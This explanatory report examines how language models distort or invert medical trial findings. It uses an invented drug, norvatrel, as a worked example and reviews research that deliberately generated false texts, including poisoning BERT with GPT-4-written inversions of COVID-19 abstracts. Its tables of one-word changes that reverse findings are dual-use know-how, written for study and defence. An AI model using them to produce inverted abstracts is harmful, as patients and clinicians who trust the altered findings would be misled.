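# How language models can reverse or distort medical research findings, and what can be done about it

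## What a medical finding says and how rewriting can change it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reword a passage of medical research in seconds. They can shorten it, put it into plain English, translate it or make it sound more formal. The new version usually reads well, but it may not report the same result. If one verb changes, a drug that kept people out of hospital can be reported as one that sent them there, even though the tone and technical terms stay the same. A model sometimes makes such a change by mistake and sometimes because a person has asked for it.

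### The parts of a finding

The most reliable evidence on whether a treatment works comes from randomised trials. Researchers recruit people with a condition, let chance decide who gets the treatment and who gets something else, often a placebo (a dummy version with no active ingredient), and compare what happens in the two groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the companion to a checklist that many medical journals endorse for trial reports, gives three reasons for leaving the choice to chance. It tends to balance the groups on everything that might affect the outcome, including things nobody has measured, so that the healthier patients don't all end up on the new drug. It lets statisticians calculate how easily luck alone could have produced the difference between the groups. It can also make blinding (keeping patients and staff unaware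 of who is getting what) easier. These benefits depend on the person enrolling patients not knowing which treatment comes next.

Random allocation also lets researchers use causal verbs. After a well-run trial, they can write that a drug "reduced" hospital admissions. If they only observed that people who happened to take the drug went into hospital less often, they should write that the drug "was associated with" fewer admissions, since those people may have been healthier to begin with.

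Here is a finding about an invented drug, norvatrel, from an equally invented trial with 1,000 people in each group:

> In adults with heart failure, norvatrel reduced hospital admissions over one year compared with placebo (15% v 20%; relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.91; P=0.003).

| Part of the finding | In the example |
|---|---|
| Population | adults with heart failure |
| Treatment | norvatrel |
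| Comparison | placebo |
| Outcome | admission to hospital within one year |
| Direction | fewer admissions with the drug |
| Size | 15% against 20%, a relative risk of 0.75 |
| Certainty | the confidence interval, the P value, and a plain "reduced" with no "may have" in front of it |

The **relative risk** is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. Here that is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75, which a newspaper would report as a 25% reduction. The **absolute risk difference** is one risk minus the other, which here is five percentage points, or one admission avoided for every 20 people treated. If the risks had been 0.3% and 0.4%, the relative risk would still be 0.75, but doctors would have to treat 1,000 people to avoid one admission. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to report both measures because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect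 when they see it only in relative terms.

A **confidence interval** is the range of effects compatible with the data. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. For norvatrel, the interval runs from a 9% to a 38% reduction in risk, so the drug probably helps, though perhaps not by much. The **P value** is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug and the placebo had the same effect. A P value of 0.003 means that this probability is three in a thousand. The P value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and a high P value does not prove that a treatment is useless, because the confidence interval often still includes an effect large enough to matter to patients.

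Readers can't tell from these numbers whether the treatment helped unless they also know the outcome. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues reproduce, 31.9% of the group that received a treatment early died or still depended on oxygen at the expected date of delivery, against 38.2% of the group that received it later and selectively. The relative risk was 0.84, and because the outcome was a bad one, a figure below 1 favored early treatment. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) uses a tuberculosis trial in Senegal as a model of clear reporting. Treatment succeeded for 88% of patients in the intervention group and 76% in the control group, an adjusted relative risk of 1.18. Because this outcome was a good one, a figure above 1 favored the intervention. Replacing "succeeded" with "failed" would reverse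 the finding without changing any of the numbers.

### What a language model does with a text and an instruction

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train the model to do this on enormous quantities of text. To make it more helpful and less harmful, they then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better.

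Suppose a user submits a prompt containing the norvatrel abstract and a request for a version that a patient could follow. The prompt becomes the model's context, and each word the model produces depends on that context and on the words it has already produced. After "In people with heart failure, norvatrel", the model is likely to produce a word such as "lowered" or "cut" and unlikely to produce "raised", because the abstract reports a reduction. If the user asks instead for the opposite conclusion, "raised" becomes more likely. Once the model has produced "raised", the rest of the passage is likely to agree with it, because the later words depend on it too.

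A language model produces faithful and distorted rewrites by the same process, which doesn't check the trial's data. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026), a review of the research, attributes the risk of error to models predicting language rather than verifying facts. It also notes that developers now add document searches and other measures that reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

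It also matters where the model runs. Users can reach a proprietary model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's supervision.

Computer scientists have long worked on a harmless kind of rewriting, which they call text style transfer. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) defines it as changing attributes such as politeness or formality without altering the rest of the text's meaning. This assumes that style can be separated from content, which is not always easy. One of the survey's examples turns a technical sentence about sleep and mental health into everyday English, and the plain version places the research "in a large group of people", although the original doesn't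 mention the group's size. Sentiment is even harder to separate from content. The survey counts it as an attribute of style, so turning a warm review into a cold one is style transfer, but in a trial report, changing whether a drug did well or badly changes the finding.

A model can change a text's style while keeping its content, or the reverse, without separating the two internally. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) describes some earlier systems that separated them and others that worked well without doing so. But models do seem to represent some meanings separately from the words that express them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it gave the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness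 and oppositeness became active each time, and only the output changed with the language. Translation differs from a change of tone, and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Still, if a model can express the same idea in different words, it is not surprising that it can also change a medical finding while keeping the style of a medical journal.

### Paraphrase, distortion and inversion

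*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language that mean the same but may differ in words and structure. Its examples show that shared wording is weak evidence of shared meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give the same advice with no words in common. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, though nearly every word stays the same.

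Whether a broader term can safely replace a specific one also depends on context. Someone whose chihuahua is ill can say "my dog is sick" without misleading anyone, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas does not necessarily dislike dogs. Medical findings are usually like the second case. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a result about type 2 diabetes in older people that becomes a result about everyone with diabetes. The new sentence is shorter and easier to read, but it covers people the researchers never studied.

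A distortion is any rewriting that changes a finding's direction, size, scope, certainty or causal meaning. Scope covers the people, treatments, comparisons and outcomes to which the finding applies. Wührl and colleagues classify changes in reported science by causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism (language meant to stir emotion). Several changes can occur in one sentence. In their main example, a paper reports a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The popular version replaces fathers with parents and adolescents with kids, and suggests that such talk "could" cause eating disorders. This widens the scope and turns a correlation into a causal claim, but "could" also makes the claim sound less certain than the original, which a check for exaggeration alone would miss.

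Two texts can differ without either distorting a finding. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a necessary first step is to establish that both describe the same finding. One sentence about norvatrel might report admissions and another deaths, and both could be accurate. Every summary also leaves something out, which is not a distortion in itself. Dropping the P value from the norvatrel sentence for a patient leaflet does little harm, but dropping "adults with heart failure" changes who is supposed to benefit.

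Inversion is the extreme case, in which the rewritten text states the opposite of the original finding. If a trial found that Norvatrel reduced hospital admissions, the plainest inversion is "Norvatrel increased hospital admissions." "Norvatrel did not reduce hospital admissions" is milder, but it is also an inversion because it denies what the trial found. A doctor who believed the first statement would take patients off the drug, whereas one who believed the second might never prescribe it.

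### Misinformation and disinformation

Distortion and inversion describe what happened to a text, while misinformation and disinformation also concern what people do with it and why. *Disinformation and public health* (2024), a World Health Organization question-and-answer page, separates the two by intent. People who spread misinformation may believe it, while disinformation involves knowing that the content is false and intending to deceive. Nan uses "misinformation" more broadly, for health claims that are inaccurate, misleading or unsupported by evidence. The broader sense is more useful for rewritten research, because readers can often establish that an inverted abstract is false long before anyone knows who made it or why. This report therefore uses "misinformation" for false or misleading content whatever the intent, and "disinformation" for the part of it that someone made or spread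 in order to deceive.

Any intent to deceive comes from the person using the model. Nan attributes models' capacity to produce health misinformation to the way they generate plausible text, not to any intent of their own. The same inverted sentence about norvatrel can therefore belong to different categories, depending on how it is produced and used. A person who requests it and posts it to frighten patients is spreading disinformation. A patient who believes it and forwards it to a support group is spreading misinformation in good faith. If the model produces it by accident while summarising the paper for a student, nobody intended the error, and it is what Nan calls an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that contradicts the material supplied to the model. A researcher who requests inverted abstracts to test a detection tool deceives nobody, as long as the texts stay in the laboratory.

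A medical finding changed in good faith can still cause harm. Health Policy Watch's *How to Treat the Disinformation 'Virus' Undermining Health and Democracy* reports that misinformation and mistrust drove angry residents to attack and burn tents housing Ebola patients at a hospital in the Democratic Republic of Congo three times within a week.

### Readers who see only the abstract

Many readers of a research paper read only the abstract, the summary at the top. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a reporting guideline for reviews that pool many studies, notes that most people using PubMed, the main search engine for medical research, look only at titles, and that only half of searches lead to a click on anything. Some readers can't read the full text, which may be behind a paywall, too slow to download on their connection, or available only in a language they don't know. *Reporting quality of abstracts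 in phase III clinical trials of systemic therapy* notes that the public abstract may be the only source on a cancer trial for doctors in community practice and in poorer countries. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues warned in 2008 that some healthcare decisions may be based on the abstract alone.

Abstracts are not always accurate. The 2025 CONSORT guidance notes that studies have found claims in abstracts that do not match the full article or do not appear in it. It also notes that abstracts often contain spin, which is reporting that makes a result look better than the data allow. A model can therefore reword an abstract faithfully and still pass on a distortion that was already in it.

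Journalists and other science writers also have to simplify technical language for the public, and they may change a finding in the process, knowingly or not. Language models are now built into search engines, chatbots and social media platforms, which, according to Nan, makes AI a routine intermediary between people and health information. Some of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and the model answers from them. If one of the documents is an inverted abstract, the person asking the question may see only an answer based on it, not the abstract itself.

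Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, argues that people looking for health information are often more receptive to apparent expertise than audiences for politics or advertising, who expect persuasion. Malkoç calls the resulting danger "clinical language shielding", in which fluent terminology and plausible citations make false claims more credible because readers judge them by how professional they sound. The framework still needs testing, and Malkoç stresses that receptivity varies a good deal between people and cultures. An abstract with a reversed finding can benefit from this effect without an invented citation, because it can keep the real trial's name, sample size and section headings, all of which are accurate.

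## The changes in wording that reverse or distort a finding

A person or a language model can distort an abstract about norvatrel while leaving nearly every sentence alone, just by changing a verb, a number or the order of two names. The table below shows eight such changes. (Norvatrel's results on kidney failure, falls and strokes are as fictional as the drug.)

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
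| Adding a negation | Norvatrel reduced hospital admissions | Norvatrel did not reduce hospital admissions |
| Replacing a verb of direction | Norvatrel reduced hospital admissions | Norvatrel increased hospital admissions |
| Swapping treatment and comparison | Fewer patients went into hospital on norvatrel than on placebo | Fewer patients went into hospital on placebo than on norvatrel |
| Altering a number | 15% v 20% | 5% v 20% |
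| Widening the population | in adults with heart failure | in adults |
| Removing a hedge | Norvatrel may reduce the risk of kidney failure | Norvatrel reduces the risk of kidney failure |
| Turning association into cause | Taking norvatrel was associated with fewer falls | Norvatrel prevented falls |
| Presenting a null result as a benefit | Norvatrel made no significant difference to strokes (3.8% v 4.0%; relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.47) | Norvatrel lowered the risk of stroke by 5% |

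### How each change works

Adding "not" is a small edit, but readers can often detect it from the surrounding text. For example, "Norvatrel did not reduce hospital admissions (15% v 20%; P=0.003)" contradicts itself, because the figures in brackets show a clear reduction.

A changed verb can be harder to spot when the sentence contains no figures. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a study of what models encode about medical claims, gives a pair of sentences based on a vitamin trial. The true sentence is "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", and the false one replaces "increases" with "decreases". The sentences are otherwise identical, so a reader can't tell which is false without knowing what the trial found.

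Swapping the treatment and its comparator can reverse a finding without adding a new word. For *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), a collection of labelled trial reports, doctors recorded whether a treatment led to an increase, a decrease or no difference in an outcome relative to its comparator. If the names are swapped, every increase becomes a decrease. Readers can't safely infer the right direction from a paper's other results, because in 62.9% of the articles at least two comparisons were labelled differently.

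A number in an abstract is difficult to change without contradicting another. If the risk is 15% in one group and 20% in the other, the relative risk is 0.75. Changing the 15% to 5% would make the correct relative risk 0.25, but the abstract would still give 0.75.

Rewording can widen the outcomes a finding covers as well as the people. Wührl and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a link between dietary magnesium and a lower risk of stroke and heart failure becomes "Magnesium potentially has many health benefits." The word "potentially" makes the claim more cautious, but "many health benefits" is still broader than the two outcomes in the original finding.

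The same instructions rate "Sunscreen might prevent skin cancer" as uncertain, "could prevent" as somewhat uncertain, "can prevent" as somewhat certain and "prevents" as certain, so changing one word can change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example. A radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase named COPD as the explanation, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too soon.

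A null result, in which a trial finds no clear difference, has no exact opposite. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* therefore labels such results as uncertain rather than pairing them with a false version. A writer can still make a null result sound like evidence of benefit or harm. The reworded stroke result in the table is arithmetically correct, since 3.8% is 5% lower than 4.0%. But it leaves out the confidence interval, which runs from a 39% reduction to a 47% increase and is too wide to show whether norvatrel prevents or causes strokes.

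### Swapping the arms of a trial

Suppose the norvatrel trial also counted deaths. Of the 1,000 patients taking the drug, 60 died, compared with 90 of the 1,000 taking placebo. If someone swaps the labels on the two groups (the "arms" of the trial) and recalculates, the results look like this:

| | Original | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on norvatrel | 60 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 |
| Deaths on placebo | 90 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
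| Relative risk | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 95% confidence interval | about 0.49 to 0.91 | about 1.10 to 2.05 |
| P value | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Risk difference | 3 percentage points fewer | 3 percentage points more |

In the original, norvatrel prevents one death for every 33 people treated. In the swapped version, it causes one.

The P value doesn't change because the calculation treats the two groups symmetrically. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the relative risk, here about −0.41. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted the result, is √(1/60 − 1/1,000 + 1/90 − 1/1,000), or about 0.16. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.41, from −0.72 to −0.09, which converts back to relative risks of 0.49 and 0.91. Swapping the labels changes −0.41 to +0.41. It only reorders the terms under the square root, so the standard error stays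 at 0.16, and the ends of the interval become 1 divided by 0.91 and 1 divided by 0.49. The result is about 2.5 standard errors from zero in both versions, and the P value in a standard two-sided test depends on that distance, regardless of sign.

Recalculation therefore can't expose the swap in the norvatrel trial, though it does catch other errors. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that 49.6% of 16,695 articles with significance tests contained at least one P value that didn't match the statistics reported with it. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* used software to extract ratios and their confidence intervals. In 0.7% of the intervals from abstracts, the estimate lay outside the interval, so at least one of the numbers had to be wrong.

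The same reversal happened by accident in a real trial. In 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a study of a three-month support programme for people hospitalised with COPD. AJMC's *Intense Support for Hospitalized Patients With COPD Results in Fewer Readmissions* (2018) reported as the main result that patients in the programme averaged 0.72 hospital stays and emergency visits for COPD over six months, compared with 1.40 for patients with usual care. An editorial in JAMA called the study "an important contribution".

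Eleven months later the researchers retracted it. Aboumatar and Wise (2019), in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error*, explained that the team had meant to recode the two groups from "1, 2" to "0, 1" but had swapped the new codes. The data analyst's test programs didn't display the group names, so they didn't reveal the mistake. The corrected figures, in AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019), were 1.40 for the programme and 0.72 for usual care. The difference was still 0.68, with the same confidence interval (0.22 to 1.15) and P value (0.004). A second main outcome, a quality-of-life score, didn't simply reverse, because the team had also mishandled missing values for some patients who died after the study period.

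Judging whether the result was plausible would have helped readers no more than checking the arithmetic. In the first version, the researchers suggested the programme might have worked because it encouraged patients to contact clinicians as soon as their symptoms worsened. After the correction, a new editorial suggested that frequent contact with nurses and closer attention to the disease might have made patients anxious and led to unnecessary care. Both explanations sound reasonable, and they concern much the same features of the programme.

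Other teams have made similar mistakes. MDedge's *Hearing Aids and Dementia Risk Study Retracted* describes a study suggesting that hearing aids might lower the risk of dementia. A coding error had switched the data for people with hearing loss who used hearing aids and those who didn't. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024) reports that researchers had put 109 people from each of two treatment groups into the other group, and that correcting this changed the main results. In all three cases, the authors had the data and reported the error to the journal themselves.

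*When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) advises trial teams to report, where possible, an outcome that should clearly differ between the groups. In a trial of iron supplements, for example, blood levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, should be higher in the group that took iron. If they are higher in the placebo group, the group labels are probably wrong. But few abstracts have room for such a measure, and someone who reverses a text on purpose can reverse that result too.

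### Distortion in news stories and tweets

People distorted findings long before language models did. Wührl and colleagues (2024) paired each of 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with a news story or tweet about it. They recruited people with degrees in related fields to label how causal and how certain each text was, decide which text in a pair was more general, and pick the most and least sensational texts from sets of four.

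| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation, or a stated absence of any relation, became a cause | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Markedly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

According to the study's summary, the causal relation changed in 54% of findings. That figure includes causal claims that became weaker, so it is not the share of reports that exaggerated. Only about one report in seven made the change to a causal claim shown in the table. Reporters also changed certainty in both directions. The most common change was from somewhat certain to certain, but 15% of the findings stated with certainty in the papers became uncertain in the report.

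These percentages are rough. The researchers chose pairs that matched closely in content and left out reports that were almost identical to the paper, so the rates don't apply to science news as a whole. The annotators also disagreed a lot. Their agreement was 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for generality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wührl and colleagues then trained models on these labels and ran them on 35,150 findings paired with news stories and 72,032 paired with tweets. In this larger set, news stories mostly kept the causal relation, while tweets often changed it and usually sounded more certain than the paper. The hand-labelled pairs show no such difference between news and tweets. The models were only moderately accurate, so the hand labels are probably more reliable for comparing the two, even though there are far fewer of them.

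The part of the paper a finding comes from may also matter. In an analysis of 1.1 million matched findings, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* reports that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate those from limitations sections. A study that compared news stories only with abstracts would miss this exaggeration.

Half of the changes listed at the start of this section have a counterpart in this research: wider populations, missing hedges, associations that become causes and null results that become effects. But none of the labels records the direction of an effect, so the study can't show how often reporters reverse a finding. If a newspaper changed "norvatrel reduced admissions" to "norvatrel increased admissions", the labels would show no distortion, because both sentences are causal, equally certain and equally general.

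### How misinformation misuses genuine papers

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, studied more serious misuse, in which people cite a real paper as proof of something it doesn't support. They collected 527 articles from HealthFeedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. Annotators went through 8,695 links to find the papers that false or misleading claims had misrepresented, then reconstructed the faulty reasoning that would lead from each paper to the claim. The dataset contains 184 arguments from 147 fact-checks, with a total of 435 gaps in reasoning.

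Every argument starts from something true. In one, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 is based on a study which found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus. But the researchers had not tested chloroquine in humans, and the virus was SARS-CoV-1, not the one that causes COVID-19. A reader has to ignore both facts to get from the study to the claim.

The annotators sorted the gaps into nine kinds of fallacy. The examples in this table apply them to norvatrel:

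| Fallacy | The error | A norvatrel example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Leaving out evidence against the claim | "Norvatrel is safe", from a paper that also reports kidney damage |
| False equivalence | Treating two things as the same because they share a trait | "Norvatrel works, so older drugs of its type must work too" |
| Hasty generalisation | Relying on too few cases | "Norvatrel cures heart failure", from a study of six patients |
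| Biased sample | Relying on unrepresentative cases | "Norvatrel suits everyone", from a trial in men under 50 |
| Causal oversimplification | Assuming a cause, or a single cause | "Norvatrel users live longer, so the drug prolongs life" |
| Composition or division | Assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse | "Norvatrel protects heart cells in a dish, so it protects patients" |
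| Ambiguity | Using an expression that has more than one meaning | "Patients responded to norvatrel", where "responded" meant a change in a blood test |
| False dilemma | Presenting two options as the only ones | "It's norvatrel or a heart transplant" |
| Impossible expectations | Rejecting a treatment because it isn't perfect | "15% of patients still went into hospital, so norvatrel doesn't work" |

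Exclusion and false equivalence account for 45.3% of all labels, partly because the annotators used exclusion for gaps that fitted no other category. Exclusion can also reverse a study's finding. For example, the claim that spike proteins produced after RNA vaccination can damage blood vessels was based on a study, but it left out the study's conclusion that vaccination could protect against such damage.

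Some of the fallacies resemble the wording changes in the first table. Biased samples and hasty generalisations widen the population a finding is said to cover, and causal oversimplification turns an association into a cause. Swapped arms and altered numbers have no equivalent among the fallacies, because Glockner and colleagues studied the gap between an intact paper and a false claim about it. When the abstract itself has been rewritten, that gap disappears. If the text reads "norvatrel increased deaths", then "norvatrel kills patients" follows with little fallacy, and a fact-checker who has only the altered version will find that the source supports the claim.

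The dataset comes from a single fact-checking organisation and mostly concerns COVID-19, so the mix of fallacies may differ for other subjects. The original version relies on the fact-checkers' descriptions of each study, but a successor, MissciPlus, adds passages from the papers themselves.

### Why partial distortion may be harder to challenge

Anyone who has the original abstract can easily refute a full inversion, such as a statement that norvatrel increased admissions when the published abstract states that it reduced them. But if the altered abstract states that norvatrel reduced admissions "in adults" instead of "in adults with heart failure", a reader who looks up the trial will find that it exists, that the drug worked and that every number is correct. To catch the error, the reader has to notice the missing phrase.

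In MBZUAI's *Combatting the spread of scientific falsehoods with NLP* (2024), Iryna Gurevych, a MISSCI researcher, calls misrepresented studies "an especially dangerous type of misinformation because it's hard for non-experts to debunk". Gurevych also notes that many fact-checking systems look for evidence against a claim, but no such evidence is available for most real-world false claims. If there is no trial of norvatrel in healthy adults, nothing contradicts the wider claim, and a critic can show only that the evidence doesn't support it.

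The critic also has to agree that the drug worked before explaining why the difference between "adults" and "adults with heart failure" matters. The person who made the claim can reply that this is nit-picking, or that every summary simplifies. Even trained annotators struggle with such judgements. In the MISSCI project, each annotator found on average only 72.5% of the reasoning gaps in the final version of an argument, although they worked from articles in which fact-checkers had already explained what was wrong.

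None of this research tested whether readers find partial distortions harder to challenge than inversions, so the argument rests on reasoning about the texts and on the experience of fact-checkers. Comparing a summary with the original also exposes an inversion only if the original is accurate. For eleven months, anyone who checked a summary of the COPD trial against the paper in JAMA would have found that they agreed, because the paper itself reported the result backwards.

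## Experiments in which models were told to reverse research texts

Researchers who build programs to fact-check claims against scientific papers need to train them on claims the papers contradict as well as claims they support. Scientists rarely publish contradicted claims in a convenient form, so the researchers make their own, and many now use language models to do it.

Older methods altered single sentences. The simplest inserts "not", but a program can learn to recognise the resulting false claims by that one word. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* describes a more convincing method that replaces a named item, such as a disease, with a related one from a database. A sentence about norvatrel and heart failure might become one about norvatrel and asthma. This changes the subject of the finding but not its direction, and if nobody has tested norvatrel in asthma, the original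 paper doesn't contradict the new claim.

Language models can reverse research findings when told to. For *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had Claude reverse conclusions, for example by changing a finding that housing vouchers reduced employment to say that they increased it. They then tested whether another model could identify the true version. *MedMeta* (2026) applies the same idea to the conclusions of medical reviews, and *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests how models respond to altered medical evidence.

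### Ten thousand false COVID-19 texts

In *Bag of Lies*, Gevers and Daelemans (2024) reversed medical texts on a much larger scale. They wanted to know what BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, would learn about a new subject from false information. BERT predates COVID-19, so they could control nearly all of its training text about the disease.

Researchers took titles, abstracts and paragraphs from LitCovid, a collection of academic publications on COVID-19, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one to support the opposite position. They asked for coherent academic prose of about the same length, and told the model not to rely on the word "not", because BERT handles simple negation badly. They also had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the originals faithfully, so that they could tell whether BERT was responding to the falsehoods or just to the style of AI-written text.

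In the larger version of each set, the 10,000 false texts cost $148.30 to generate, or about 1.5 cents each, and the 10,000 faithful paraphrases cost $111.96, or about 1.1 cents each. The false texts probably cost more because their instructions were longer, and OpenAI charges for input as well as output. Gevers and Daelemans stopped at 10,000 texts per set because they had limited resources.

They then compared the sets on two measures of style. Flesch Reading Ease estimates readability from the length of words and sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so predictable text scores low. The original papers were the hardest to read and had the highest perplexity. The paraphrases were the easiest to read and the most predictable, and the false texts fell in between. A reader who took smooth prose as a sign of reliability would therefore have preferred the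 false texts to the originals.

Neither measure shows whether a rewrite is false. Gevers and Daelemans checked a sample by hand, but they don't report how many texts they read, what they counted as a success or how many passed. Some of the source texts may have had no finding to reverse, such as a title like "COVID-19 in children" that only names a topic. The dataset contains 10,000 texts that were meant to be false, but nobody has published a count of how many are.

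### What BERT learned from them

BERT learns by filling in gaps, so Gevers and Daelemans trained a fresh copy on each set of texts in one pass, hiding 15% of the tokens for it to guess. They then trained every copy on labelled claims from Check-COVID, a fact-checking test that pairs claims from news articles with scientific evidence, and measured how well each copy sorted other claims into "support" and "refute".

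The score is the macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each label, F1 combines two things: how many of the claims given that label deserved it, and how many of the claims that deserved it received it. The macro F1 is the average for the two labels. These are the results for the 10,000-text sets, with a copy of BERT that had no extra training as the baseline:

| Extra training | BERT-base | BERT-large |
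|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.76 | 65.56 |
| Original research texts | 60.72 | 66.28 |
| Faithful paraphrases | 64.32 | 65.64 |
| False rewrites | 63.88 | 66.00 |
| False rewrites, words shuffled | 64.00 | 64.28 |
| Reddit comments on COVID-19 | 64.56 | 65.48 |

Training on falsehoods raised the score of the smaller model, BERT-base, by about two points, a small but statistically significant gain (P=0.03). The faithful paraphrases did not do significantly better than the false texts, and the genuine papers didn't help. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that AI-written text is more regular and so easier for BERT to learn from. None of the extra training made a significant difference for BERT-large.

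The shuffled texts are the best reason not to conclude that false training data are harmless. When a passage's words are in random order, BERT can't learn from it whether masks prevent infection. Yet the copy of BERT-base trained on shuffled falsehoods scored 64.00, slightly more than the copy trained on them in order. The gain must come mostly from learning the vocabulary of the pandemic. The genuine papers support this reading, because training on 10,000 of them left BERT-base's score slightly below where it started. Since the test gives no credit for true facts, there is no reason to expect it to penalise false ones.

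The experiment has other limits. Each copy of BERT was later trained on correctly labelled claims, which may have overridden what it had learned earlier, and Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that the models may not have retained the information at all. BERT also only chose between two labels, so the experiment doesn't show how likely a chatbot trained on the same texts would be to repeat them to a patient. It covered one disease, one test and at most 10,000 false texts.

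### Training fact-checkers on negated claims

In *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made false claims for the more usual purpose of training fact-checkers. Their dataset has about 109,000 claims, of which about 62,000 are supposed to contradict a paper. Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the supported claims from the results, discussion and conclusion sections of research papers. To produce the false ones, the team changed a claim's numbers, swapped its named items, paired it with the wrong paper or had Llama negate it.

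One of their printed examples concerns AdaBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The claim describes a "12.7x to 29.3x slowdown" and a model 11.5 to 17 times larger, evidently reversing a claim that AdaBERT was faster and smaller. The figures are precise, and the sentence reads like a real result. But the dataset labels the evidence printed next to it as refuting the claim, when that evidence is about a collection of word pairs and doesn't mention AdaBERT.

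A fact-checker based on BERT got 98.5% of the answers right on the dataset's own test, but 72.8% on SciFact, an older collection whose claims people wrote by hand. That is only somewhat better than the 64% a program would get by always answering "supported", since 830 of the 1,293 SciFact claims are supported. The best of the team's programs reached 82.3%. SciFact differs in subject and has much shorter evidence, which may account for some of the drop, but a fall of 26 points suggests that the BERT program had partly learned to recognise how the team made its false claims.

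For *CaseFacts* (2026), a dataset of legal claims, the first false claims the model wrote averaged 212 characters and were full of conditions beginning with words like "unless". A fact-checker could have spotted many of them by their length alone, so the researchers had the model rewrite them as short general principles, which cut the average to 108 characters.

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, avoided the problem by taking real claims from published papers and altering the figure or table that supported each one. True and false claims therefore both keep their original wording, and a program has to look at the data to tell them apart.

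Kumar and colleagues had four annotators with a background in computer science rate 100 claims for fluency, accuracy and other qualities. The team reports how closely the annotators agreed (between 0.69 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but not what ratings they gave, so readers can't tell whether the annotators thought the claims were good or bad. Even from a full set of ratings, readers would learn little about clinical findings, because the papers in the examples are about computing and the team lists medicine as future work.

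### Why a source text makes the task easier

Writing a false study from nothing is harder than reversing a real one. Májovský (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, had ChatGPT write up a fictional trial of electrical brain stimulation for depression. The 1,992-word article, with 17 references, took about an hour to produce. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist and a statistician reviewed it and thought it looked convincing overall, but eight of the references were flawed, including four to papers that don't exist. The averages in one table didn't match those in the text. The psychiatrist also noticed that far more patients had improved than in real studies.

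A model that reverses an existing abstract has far less to invent. The source supplies the disease, the drug, the number of patients, the technical terms and the order of the sections. Its figures are plausible because they came from a real trial. In the norvatrel abstract, the model needed to change only the words and numbers that show which group did better.

The model also doesn't need to work out what would make the reversed finding true. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested a similar skill. It gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam and asked for a small, realistic change to each patient's case that would make a different answer correct. One model succeeded on a question about the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, by raising the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose. Another failed on a question about a bowel disease because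 it only changed the patient from a man to a woman, which didn't affect the answer.

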